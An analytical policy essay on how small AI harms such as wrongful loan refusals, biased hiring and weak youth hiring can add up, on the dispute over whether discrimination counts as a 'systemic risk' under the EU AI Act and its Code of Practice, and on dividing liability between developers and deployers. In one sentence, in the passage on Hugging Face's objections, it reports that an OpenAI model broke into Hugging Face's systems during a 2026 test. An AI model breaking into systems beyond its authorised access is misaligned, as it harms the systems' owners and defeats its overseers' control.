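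Smaller harms can add up to an intolerable one by reducing a country's capacity to withstand shocks. Suppose a country can withstand a shock of up to 100 units, and AI-related disruptions reduce that capacity by 5 units a year. A financial panic of 60 units would not cause collapse in the first year, but it would after nine years, when capacity has fallen to 55. An investigator who studied only the panic would miss the earlier disruptions, which were most of the cause.

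Kasirzadeh's scenario combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance and loss of trust, economic instability, and violations of rights. Companies usually classify many of these harms as social risks and keep them separate from catastrophes. If she is right, that separation is unsafe even for someone who cares only about catastrophes.

Others have described slow catastrophes too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, traces the idea to Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that values might erode over a long period but that near-term choices could still determine the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. In their account, catastrophe would not require a final shock, because institutions could stop serving human interests.

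In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would limit it. When people see their society deteriorating, they organise, protest and change the law. In the simple model, repairs of 5 units a year would keep the country's capacity at 100 indefinitely, and repairs of 3 units would delay the fatal panic from the ninth year to the twenty-first.

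This is a strong objection to treating the scenarios as forecasts, but a weaker one to the claim that such a collapse is possible, since repairs may be too slow. Jedlička doesn't expect a smooth recovery either. He argues that conflict over AI could be highly disruptive, and that the expectation of very advanced AI might cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

Neither side has measured how fast the damage or the repairs would happen. Kasirzadeh suggests setting critical thresholds for social risks using historical precedents, expert opinion and continuous monitoring, but she leaves it to other researchers to work out what those thresholds are. Her hypothesis is a good reason to monitor accumulated harm, but a regulator couldn't yet use it to decide whether 100,000 wrongful refusals a year bring a country measurably closer to collapse.

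### When society can correct a slow harm

The main reason for leaving slow harms out of the intolerable category is that society has time to notice and correct them. Jedlička's objection resembles this reasoning, and OpenAI's requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable relies on it.

Correction can greatly reduce the total harm. Suppose a regulator takes 18 months to notice the lending errors, a year to prove them and six months to get the system replaced. By then 300,000 people have lost $600 million. If 60 per cent of them receive full compensation, $240 million remains uncompensated, less than a quarter of the five-year loss. No regulator can do anything similar for people killed in an attack.

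But somebody first has to notice the harm, and a refused applicant knows only about their own refusal. Even the lender may not know it has made a mistake, because it sees which borrowers fail to repay but never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The system could therefore look excellent in the lender's records while turning away 100,000 good borrowers a year. The lender could check by approving a small random sample of the applicants the system would refuse and seeing how many repay. That costs money, and a lender that believes its system works has little reason to try.

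*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with everyday AI use. Repeated decisions or feedback between systems can cause harm without any one event clearly breaking a rule, which makes the harm harder to recognise and to blame on anyone. The paper argues that low visibility doesn't make a harm less significant. That is true, but low visibility isn't evidence that a harm exists, so it justifies looking for harm before it justifies stopping a system.

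Correction also becomes harder when institutions depend on the system. Replacing the lending system might cost $100 million in its first year, while the lenders still employ experienced loan officers. The cost might rise by $150 million a year as those officers leave and other firms build products around the system's scores. A regulator who compares the replacement cost with the next year's harm would replace the system in the first year, when spending $100 million prevents a $200 million loss. In the second year, replacement would cost $250 million, so the regulator would leave the system in place, even though it would do $1 billion of harm over the next five years.

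If every lender adopts the system, there are also no other lenders to compare its results with, so a refusal rate that would have looked alarming next to a competitor's becomes the normal rate.

Some damage continues after its cause has gone. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012) that Canadian students who graduated in a typical recession initially earned about 9 per cent less. The gap halved within five years and disappeared after ten, so an economic recovery didn't immediately undo the damage. If the gap shrank steadily, the total loss was about 45 per cent of a year's pay.

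Raman and colleagues would rather prevent intolerable harms than respond to them. Prevention is easiest to defend when victims can't see the harm or when replacing the system becomes more expensive every year. Monitoring is a reasonable alternative when errors are visible and a lender can easily return to its old methods. Reversibility therefore depends largely on the institutions around a system, and a company that excludes every slow harm in advance is assuming that those institutions will work.

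### Why job loss is the hard case

A wrongful refusal is a mistake, so few people would object to preventing it. But job loss from AI may happen when the technology works as intended. An employer that replaces ten clerks with a cheaper system may lower its prices and violate nobody's rights. Governments have usually allowed new machines to displace workers, and many people have benefited.

The Berkeley threshold applies only when displacement leaves large groups destitute. This is closer to Scanlon's view than to Norcross's. A destitute person has a stronger complaint than a customer who would have to pay slightly more, so cheaper services for millions wouldn't make the destitution acceptable. But the number of people harmed still matters, because the threshold requires large groups.

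Suppose a model displaces a million workers in each of two countries. One country pays them 70 per cent of their former wages for two years and helps them retrain. The other pays 30 per cent for six months. A year later, those who haven't found work have an income in the first country and none in the second, so the model might cross the threshold only in the second.

This is not a contradiction, because danger also depends on the surroundings. A dam above a town is more dangerous than an identical dam above an empty valley. Raman and colleagues also want regulators to decide how severe a harm their own society will accept, and developers to keep their models within those limits.

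It does create practical problems, though. A developer usually releases a model in many countries at once. If it withholds the model wherever benefits are low, people in poorer countries lose a useful product because of their governments' policies. If it releases the model everywhere, a later cut in benefits could make a tolerable release intolerable. Taxpayers in the generous country would also pay for the protection that makes the developer's product acceptable.

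*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that developers can do little about this risk by changing the model, because the general abilities that displace workers are largely the ones people want. Much of the mitigation would have to come afterwards, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. This fits the Berkeley threshold's emphasis on mitigations, but it makes a threshold for developers a less obvious remedy.

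### What the employment data show

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used American records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. The economists divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how far language models could take over an occupation's tasks.

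They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, it rose by about 4 per cent.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers there had been in the exposed occupations, there were now 89, and there would have been 110 if employment had grown as fast as in the other groups. The shortfall is (110 − 89) ÷ 110, or 19 per cent. By the same measure, it was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

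The 19 per cent gap can reflect young people taking jobs in other occupations, as well as young people losing work. For example, two groups of occupations might each have 100 young workers. If ten people who would have joined the exposed group take jobs in the other group instead, the totals become 90 and 110, a gap of 18 per cent with nobody out of work. In the real data, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 2 per cent while every older group grew, so changes of occupation probably don't explain the whole gap. A regulator applying the Berkeley threshold would still need to know where the missing workers went and whether they could support themselves.

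Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging in some ways before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the economists account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Two findings, however, support an AI explanation. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them.

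Other economists doubt the AI explanation. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called it flawed in response to an earlier version of the study. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in four English-speaking economies between 2017 and 2025. According to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring largely disappeared when they separated it from the effect of remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found remains after adjusting for remote work. Both results could be correct, because Lambert and Schindler measured new hires and Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured total employment.

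The French evidence is more tentative. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), reports an apparent slowdown in young people's employment but concludes that existing studies are not enough to determine AI's total effect. It also warns that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

The effect may grow. Genre and Parpais of the Banque de France report on a survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, and firms expected it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. Firms' expectations are weak evidence of what they will do.

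The Canadian evidence offers less support for an AI effect on employment. Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Statistics Canada, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. They could not tell whether recent trends reflected AI or other causes, such as adjustment after the pandemic, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for falling youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*, which also uses Statistics Canada data, reports that almost 90 per cent of firms that had adopted AI saw no change in employment, but that hiring for coding-intensive jobs had dropped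 sharply.

When researchers do find a problem, it is usually in hiring rather than dismissals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this in the United States. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations, while workers in exposed and less exposed occupations left or lost their jobs at similar rates. CSLS's *The Weakest Link* attributes more than 89 per cent of the recent rise in Canadian youth unemployment to weak hiring of all kinds. It adds that long spells of youth unemployment can now last almost a year, more than twice as long as in 2023.

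Harm is especially difficult to notice and correct when AI leads firms to hire fewer people. A dismissed worker knows who dismissed them and can ask why, but a graduate who misses out on a job that was never advertised has nobody to complain to. There is also no record connecting the missing job to AI.

So far, none of this evidence comes close to showing that AI has crossed the Berkeley threshold in these countries. A slower start to many careers is a serious harm, but it is not mass destitution. But the evidence suggests that a government waiting for mass redundancies could miss an effect that begins with the youngest workers.

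### Tracing job losses to one model

Even if AI caused the whole American gap, nobody could say how much of it came from a particular model. Payroll records show a worker's occupation and employer but not the software the employer uses, and the exposure estimates describe occupations in general. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't would help, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that adopters may already differ from other firms, that measures of adoption are poor, and that firms may change their hiring before adopting AI. A firm that adopts AI can also take business from one that doesn't, so jobs may disappear at a company that never used it.

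Even with better data, it would be unclear how much of the harm to attribute to each developer. Suppose five equally good models together eliminate 100,000 jobs, and each has a fifth of the market. Dividing the losses by market share makes each developer responsible for 20,000. But if one developer withdrew its model, most of its customers would switch to another, and perhaps only 1,000 jobs would be saved. A threshold of 10,000 lost jobs per model would therefore rule out all five models if losses were divided by market share, but none if each model were held responsible only for the jobs that withdrawing it would save.

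Parfit's torturers are in the same position, since each can truthfully say that stopping alone would make almost no difference. Parfit proposed judging what they do together. For job losses, that would mean setting a limit for all five models combined, and no developer could ensure on its own that the limit was met.

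## Whether a systemic risk must come from advanced capabilities: the EU dispute

The EU's AI Act could require a developer to consider accumulated harm before releasing a model, because developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". Lawmakers who negotiated the Act and the experts who turned it into practical instructions have disagreed about whether large-scale discrimination can be left off the list of risks that all these developers must assess. The disagreement is about a few words in the Act's definition of systemic risk.

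### Three conditions in one sentence

Article 3 of the EU AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. To see how they work, suppose a general-purpose model underlies 1,000 hiring products that all give applicants from one ethnic group unfairly low scores.

The risk must first be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Bias in the hiring products might not meet this condition, because much weaker models can be biased too.

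The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through "their reach" or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right in the EU, so widespread bias in hiring would probably meet this condition.

Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which in this case runs from the developer through software firms to employers. A bias that 1,000 products inherit from one model clearly meets this condition.

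The grammar of Article 3 favours a fairly narrow definition. The word "or" makes reach an alternative to harmful effects, but the condition about capabilities comes before both. Under this wording, a model's wide reach isn't enough without a link to advanced capabilities.

The meaning of "specific to" is less clear. On a strict reading, a risk is specific to advanced capabilities only if less capable models don't pose it. Because the most advanced models keep changing, a risk could then stop being systemic just as it became hardest to contain, which lawmakers can hardly have wanted. For example, if small, free models could one day guide a novice through making a biological weapon, that risk would no longer be specific to the most advanced models.

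On a looser reading, the risk only has to be closely connected with advanced capabilities. Suppose 100 employers screen applicants with an older model, and 10,000 adopt its successor because it is more capable. If each employer wrongly rejects ten people a year, the total rises from 1,000 to 100,000 at the same error rate. The new capabilities led to wider adoption, which caused the extra harm. But a price cut could have had the same effect, so it is debatable whether even this harm is specific to the capabilities.

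The EU AI Act's recitals don't settle whether a systemic risk must come from advanced capabilities. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles. *Recital 110* gives the spread of discriminatory content as an example of a systemic risk, and adds that such risks increase with both capabilities and reach. *Recital 111* states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", but the same sentence allows a model to qualify as presenting systemic risks through its reach instead.

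Article 51 of the EU AI Act also takes reach into account in determining which models have the extra duties. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that it has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to them. The criteria for that decision, listed in Annex XIII, include reach, which the Commission presumes to be high once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

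This is a problem for the strict reading. The Commission could designate a moderately capable model because thousands of firms rely on it. Its developer would then have to assess systemic risks, but under the strict reading the model might not pose any, because none of its risks would be specific to advanced capabilities. An interpretation that leaves part of a law without effect is usually a poor one.

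### From five risks to four

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote it in consultation with around 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The first draft, in November 2024, gave six examples of systemic risk, which DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* lists as cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination.

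The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, wanted a broader description of the last of these. CDT (2024) objected that the term "large-scale" might lead developers to neglect small minorities, whom discrimination law exists to protect. For example, discrimination by a model against every member of a community of 3,000 people might not count as large-scale. CDT also thought the description should not be limited to "illegal" discrimination, since it is unclear how existing law applies to these models.

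The second draft, which the European Commission published on 19 December 2024, kept both qualifiers. It required signatories to assess five risks: cyberattacks, weapons, large-scale manipulation, loss of human oversight, and large-scale illegal discrimination. The drafters attributed discrimination to a model's propensities. They were thinking of automated decisions about large numbers of people, and products that inherit a discriminatory pattern from the model they are built on.

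The drafters excluded intentional misuse, so this category would have covered hiring software with a bias nobody had asked for, but not an employer who told a model to reject everyone over 50. They also explained that capabilities "are not risks in themselves".

Under this draft, signatories would have had to define an unacceptable level of each risk they identified, so every signatory would have had to define one for discrimination. They could have defined these levels by expected harm or by the scale and type of use, as well as by capabilities.

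The Berkeley authors cited this draft in February 2025 to support their wider definition. On 11 March, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) removed discrimination from the mandatory list, leaving only cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It put discrimination in an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration", along with privacy, child sexual abuse material, threats to democracy and major accidents.

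Critics called the second list optional, and it nearly was. Signatories still had to select any risk on it that was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the drafters explained that they had shortened the mandatory list to focus on risks specific to such capabilities, so a developer could easily conclude that discrimination didn't meet that condition.

### The drafters' reasons

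The drafters gave two reasons for the change. They read Article 3 as requiring a focus on risks specific to advanced capabilities. They also said that some of the risks they removed were serious but "better addressed" under the AI Act's rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA).

Only the first reason is really about what the Act means. Developers have a duty to assess discrimination under these provisions if it is a systemic risk and not otherwise, whether or not other laws also cover it. The second reason better supports the view that little would be lost by leaving discrimination out.

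The first reason is somewhat persuasive, given the order of the phrases in the definition. But the drafters had used the same condition in December, when they chose the five risks partly by considering whether each was specific to high-impact capabilities. The Act had not changed since then, but the drafters had received 336 responses to the second draft and had evidently changed their minds about how to apply the condition.

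They also can't have removed discrimination just because it comes from a propensity, since their descriptions of manipulation and loss of control mention propensities too.

A short list has the same practical advantages as a narrow company framework, and the drafters said they were trying to keep the process feasible.

Another argument for the shorter list was that it would make compliance easy, because many companies already had similar safety frameworks. In *Civil society’s urgent warning*, an open letter published by CDT, signatories including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights group 5Rights replied that all but one of the frameworks the drafters mentioned failed to address human rights and child sexual abuse material meaningfully. This is a good reply, because a company's existing practice can show that a test is feasible but not what the law requires.

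Others thought even the short list was too long. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) accepted that developers could measure and reduce the risk of cyberattacks, but argued that the other three mandatory risks lacked the scientific consensus needed to prove that a developer had been careful. It called loss of control closer to science fiction than a plausible hazard. Events have weakened this objection. Later in 2025, several developers could not rule out that their models would help novices with biological weapons, and in 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

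But Hugging Face had noticed that, for the December list, the drafters also considered whether developers could assess a risk and whether anyone had shown how. Discrimination meets these criteria at least as well as loss of control does, because researchers had been testing models with pairs of job applications for some time. So the difficulty of measuring discrimination doesn't explain why the drafters removed it.

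### Reach and the gaps in other laws

CDT and its allies argued that the Act covers harm from wide use as well as harm from new abilities. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) traces Recital 110 to the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for developers of advanced AI. That code explicitly mentions harmful bias and discrimination. Caroli worked on the AI Act as a European Parliament staffer, so she is well placed to know where the text came from.

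Their example is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to DeepSeek, R1 took too little computing power to train to qualify automatically as a model with systemic risk. The Commission could still designate it on other grounds, such as its number of users, but under the third draft DeepSeek could then have signed the Code without doing anything about harmful bias. A weaker model with just as many users would have been a better example, because Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors also describe R1 as comparable to some of the most advanced models of its day.

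CDT also examined each law that was supposed to cover discrimination and found that these laws apply mainly to other companies or other problems.

| Law | Whom it mainly binds | What it leaves out, according to CDT |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act's rules for systems | Companies that build or use AI systems | Risks in the underlying model that a system's builder can't reasonably reduce |
| GDPR | Organisations that handle personal data | Some models, since regulators decide case by case whether the law applies to a model |
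| DSA | For risk assessments, platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly EU users | Developers that don't run such a service |
| DMA | Large companies designated as "gatekeepers" | Any duty to assess risks to fundamental rights |

A developer might sell access to its model but run no platform or search engine. If a start-up builds hiring software on that model and discovers that it gives some applicants unfairly low scores, the start-up can change its instructions to the model or add a check on the results. Only the developer can retrain the model, but none of these laws clearly requires it to look for the problem. CDT adds that the third draft did not require developers to tell such customers what they had done to detect bias.

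CDT concludes that the assessment of these risks would "likely fall through the cracks". That is fair as a description of the developer's position, but applicants would still have some protection, because European equality law applies to employers whether or not they use AI, and the AI Act places duties on those who build and use hiring systems. The gap in assessment matters most when many products inherit the same bias from one model.

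An inconsistency in the Act also supports CDT's side. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. On the drafters' reading, a developer might have to report large-scale discrimination after it happened without having had to assess the risk beforehand.

### Whether larger models are more prejudiced

CDT also cited research suggesting that some prejudice gets worse as models grow. This argument would succeed even if a systemic risk must come from advanced capabilities.

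In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English, and asked about the people who had written them. The models were not told anyone's race, but they still matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. Larger models processed the dialect better and expressed less open racism, but they were more prejudiced against its speakers.

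If this pattern were general, discrimination would increase with capabilities, as the drafters expected of a systemic risk. But the smaller models were prejudiced too, so the finding satisfies the looser reading of "specific to" and not the strict one. The study is also dated, since its newest model, GPT-4, is now several generations behind.

In the CV tests described earlier, the bias towards white names did not persist in later models. We can't infer from this that those models are unbiased about dialect, because Hofmann and colleagues found that a model could appear fair when race was explicit and still be prejudiced against a way of speaking.

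More recently, Minh Duc Bui and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) that every model they tested associated dialect speakers with more negative traits and showed the same bias in decisions about them. Dialect prejudice therefore hadn't disappeared by 2025, and it also affected a major European language. But this doesn't establish that the most capable models of late 2026 are more prejudiced than smaller ones, which CDT's argument requires.

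### What the final Code requires

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) keeps the third draft's four mandatory risks. Every signatory must assess its model for risks from weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, even if it thinks they are unlikely.

Signatories must also search for other systemic risks, in three steps:

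1. They compile a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic. They "will draw upon" a set of examples, which includes risks to non-discrimination, privacy and economic security.
2. They analyse the nature and sources of each risk. Possible sources include discriminatory bias and the number of people and businesses that use the model.
3. They decide which of the risks are systemic. A systemic risk must have three "essential characteristics", which repeat the conditions in Article 3. The first is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.

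So a signatory has to consider discrimination but doesn't have to conclude that it is a systemic risk. From CDT's point of view, this improves on the third draft because signatories must now search for other risks. But the condition that had kept discrimination off the mandatory list remains. The Code also lists characteristics that only contribute to a finding of systemic risk. One is that the risk grows with the model's reach, so reach can strengthen the case for a finding but can't replace the link to capabilities.

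If a developer decides at the third step that discrimination is a systemic risk, it must work out how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the harm's probability and severity, and monitor the model after release. If it decides otherwise, the Code requires none of this for discrimination.

Developers also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, though they must justify their criteria. For each of the four mandatory risks, they must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The tiers may also incorporate propensities or risk estimates. For any other systemic risk, developers may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For example, a developer could limit the difference between the rates at which its model recommends equally qualified applicants from different groups.

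The developer then adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that might fail. It may go ahead only if it finds every systemic risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce the risk and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Companies made a similar promise at Seoul. But Samwald and colleagues give no limit on the probability or severity of harm, so two developers could both follow the Code and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

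### Which reading fits the Act better

The definition supports the drafters' view that a systemic risk needs some link to advanced capabilities. CDT's side is right that lawmakers cared about reach, but the provisions that mention reach most clearly are about which models to regulate. A court would have to ignore the first condition in Article 3 to treat reach as sufficient for every risk.

The definition doesn't justify leaving out all discrimination, however, because the link to capabilities varies from case to case. If a model sorts CVs by keyword, much simpler software could do the same damage. But suppose a new model is the first that can hold convincing job interviews by telephone, and it marks down applicants who speak in dialect. Thousands of employers might then use it. The harm would depend on an advanced capability as well as a bias, so there is a good case for calling it systemic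 even on a fairly strict reading.

The final Code fits the Act better than the second and third drafts did, because it allows a risk to count as systemic for some models and not others. The second draft treated large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk for every covered model, and the third gave developers an easy reason to dismiss it. The main remaining ambiguity is how closely a risk must be linked to advanced capabilities.

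Evidence of what lawmakers intended favours a loose link between systemic risk and advanced capabilities. In March 2025, representatives of the Parliament and the Council who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission to object to the third draft. According to the civil society letter, they thought that systemic risks were significant because of their reach or negative effects and needed no further narrowing. The negotiators' letter is useful evidence, but it was written after the Act passed and can't change its wording. The part that the civil society groups quote also begins after the disputed condition about capabilities.

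Some of the Commission's own researchers have taken the wider view. A report from its Joint Research Centre proposes a way to measure reach, and treats bias in widely used models as a systemic risk "regardless of whether their capabilities are at the technological frontier". The report offers a method for classifying models. It isn't a binding interpretation of the Act, which only the EU's Court of Justice can give.

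### Since the Code took effect

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on systemic risk. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act, so the meaning of "systemic risk" matters to Meta too.

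The Act's duties for these developers began to apply on 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 by demanding information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers only the four systemic risks that the Code makes mandatory, which suggests that the mandatory list has had much more influence than the wider search. Discrimination is not among the four. OpenAI may have considered discrimination and decided that it wasn't specific to advanced capabilities, or may have given it little thought.

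Signatories must describe their search for other risks in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They have to publish only a summary of it, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office can therefore check whether a developer gave a serious reason for leaving discrimination out, but a job applicant or a civil society group usually can't.

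## Who should set the limit and answer for harm in deployment

The Berkeley argument's last premise is that thresholds for frontier developers are a suitable remedy for accumulated harm. The EU's Code of Practice already lets developers set a limit on discrimination if they decide the risk is systemic. Many people would reply that developers are the wrong companies to set this limit, because banks and employers, not developers, refuse loans and reject job applicants.

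### The case against a developer's threshold

A developer knows little about how its customers use a model. Suppose a bank buys a lending product from a software vendor, and the product uses a frontier model to score each application. The developer can count the requests, but it doesn't know that the bank refused everyone who scored below 60, or that the bank then raised the cut-off to 70 after some bad debts. If the higher cut-off doubles the gap between two groups' refusal rates, a developer that had promised to keep the gap small would break its promise without changing anything, and it might never find out.

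The bank knows all of this and is already responsible for it. American and European laws forbid lenders and employers to discriminate, whether a person or a program makes the decision, and the applicant knows whom to complain to.

A second duty might also weaken the first. If the developer and the bank must both prevent the same unfair refusals, each may check less because it expects the other to check. After something goes wrong, the bank can say it relied on the developer's tests, and the developer can say the bank chose the cut-off.

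Supporters of developer thresholds can reply that only the developer can retrain a model that many products share. A bank can change vendors, but that may not help if several vendors build on the same model.

A single lender may also have too few applicants to notice a problem. Suppose 200 small lenders use the same model, and each receives 100 applications a year from each of two groups. Each lender approves 60 in the first group and 54 in the second. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten, so no lender has much reason to worry. Together, the lenders approve 12,000 of 20,000 applicants from the first group and 10,800 of 20,000 from the second. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, and 1,200 more people in the second group would have received loans if their approval rate had matched the first group's.

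This is a good argument for collecting results centrally, but a weaker one for giving the job to the developer. The developer sees requests and answers, not the lender's final decisions or the applicants' ethnicity. Its contracts may prevent it from keeping business customers' data, and if it has published the model's weights, it may see nothing. The vendor often sees more. The hiring company pymetrics, for example, held the results of 156 employers.

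The worry about blurred responsibility is strongest when two companies have the same duties. It is much weaker if the developer must test whether the model scores matched applications differently and the bank must check whom it refuses. Either company could then fail its duty even if the other met its own.

### High-risk systems in Europe

European law already separates some of these duties. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). The rules on models apply to developers, while the rules on AI used in hiring and lending apply mainly to vendors and deployers.

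The Act classes software as high-risk if a company intends it to filter job applications, evaluate candidates or assess a person's creditworthiness, with a few exceptions such as tools that detect fraud. The vendor, which the Act calls the provider, must manage the product's risks throughout its life, examine its data for bias, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The vendor must also keep collecting information about the product's performance after selling it. This monitoring is the closest the Act comes to requiring anyone to track the total effect of a hiring tool, but it covers one vendor's product at a time.

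Deployers have fewer duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must warn the provider and the authorities of risks and incidents. Employers must tell workers and their representatives when they use such a system at work, and deployers must also tell people when a system helps make decisions about them.

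A bank must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before it uses AI to check creditworthiness, according to VDE, a German engineering association. Public bodies and private firms that provide public services must make this assessment too, but ordinary private employers need not. A bank may therefore have to examine the effects of its lending software more closely than those of its hiring software.

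A deployer can also take on the vendor's duties, as the law firm Taylor Wessing points out. An employer does so, for example, by turning a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking CVs. The chatbot's supplier must normally provide information and technical access, although the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* protects the supplier's trade secrets. The supplier can avoid this duty by stating clearly that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer would then be responsible for a system it could not fully inspect or retrain.

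None of these rules sets a maximum number of wrongful rejections. The vendor must reduce risk until it judges what remains acceptable, so the Act leaves much the same decision to vendors as the Code leaves to developers.

Most of these duties don't yet apply. Vendors and deployers were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for hiring and credit systems to 2 December 2027. The regulation took effect six days before the August deadline. Lawmakers had separated it from a larger package of reforms to meet that deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

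The delay happened mainly because companies lacked technical standards they could use to show compliance. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The missing standards are a fair reason to delay inspections of technical details, but a less convincing reason to delay simple duties, such as telling job applicants that an employer uses AI.

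The delay also prolongs harm. A tool that wrongly rejects 50,000 applicants a year, as in the earlier example, would wrongly reject about 67,000 in the additional 16 months. Some products may escape the rules for longer. The law firm Cooley explains that a vendor that lawfully begins selling a product before the new date may keep selling it without meeting the additional obligations, as long as the design doesn't materially change. A vendor with a biased but popular product would therefore have a reason not to redesign it.

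Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus from the opposite direction. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were largely cosmetic, so the EU only delayed the problem. Her objection and the objection about continuing harm could both be right, because delaying a burdensome rule doesn't make it lighter or protect anyone in the meantime.

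European equality law and data protection law still apply in the meantime, and data protection law can apply to vendors too. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders, itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender then relies heavily. Otherwise both companies could deny responsibility, the lender because it hadn't produced the score and the agency because it hadn't refused the loan.

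### Colorado's rewritten law

Colorado tried to give developers and deployers parallel duties. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, required both to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Deployers had to assess their systems every year. If a developer discovered that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general and the deployers it knew of.

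These duties never took effect. In August 2025 the legislature moved their start from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 it replaced them with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the yearly assessments. Developers must give deployers documentation about a tool's intended uses and limitations. Deployers must tell people that the tool is in use, explain its role after an unfavourable decision, and let them correct wrong data and request human review.

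Colorado's existing discrimination law remains in force, and the new act lets courts divide liability between a developer and a deployer according to fault. If unfair rejections cost applicants $1 million, a court might hold the vendor 70 per cent at fault for a biased score and the employer 30 per cent for ignoring complaints. The vendor would owe $700,000 and the employer $300,000. This partly addresses the worry about blurred responsibility, since two companies can both be held responsible without either paying for the other's mistakes.

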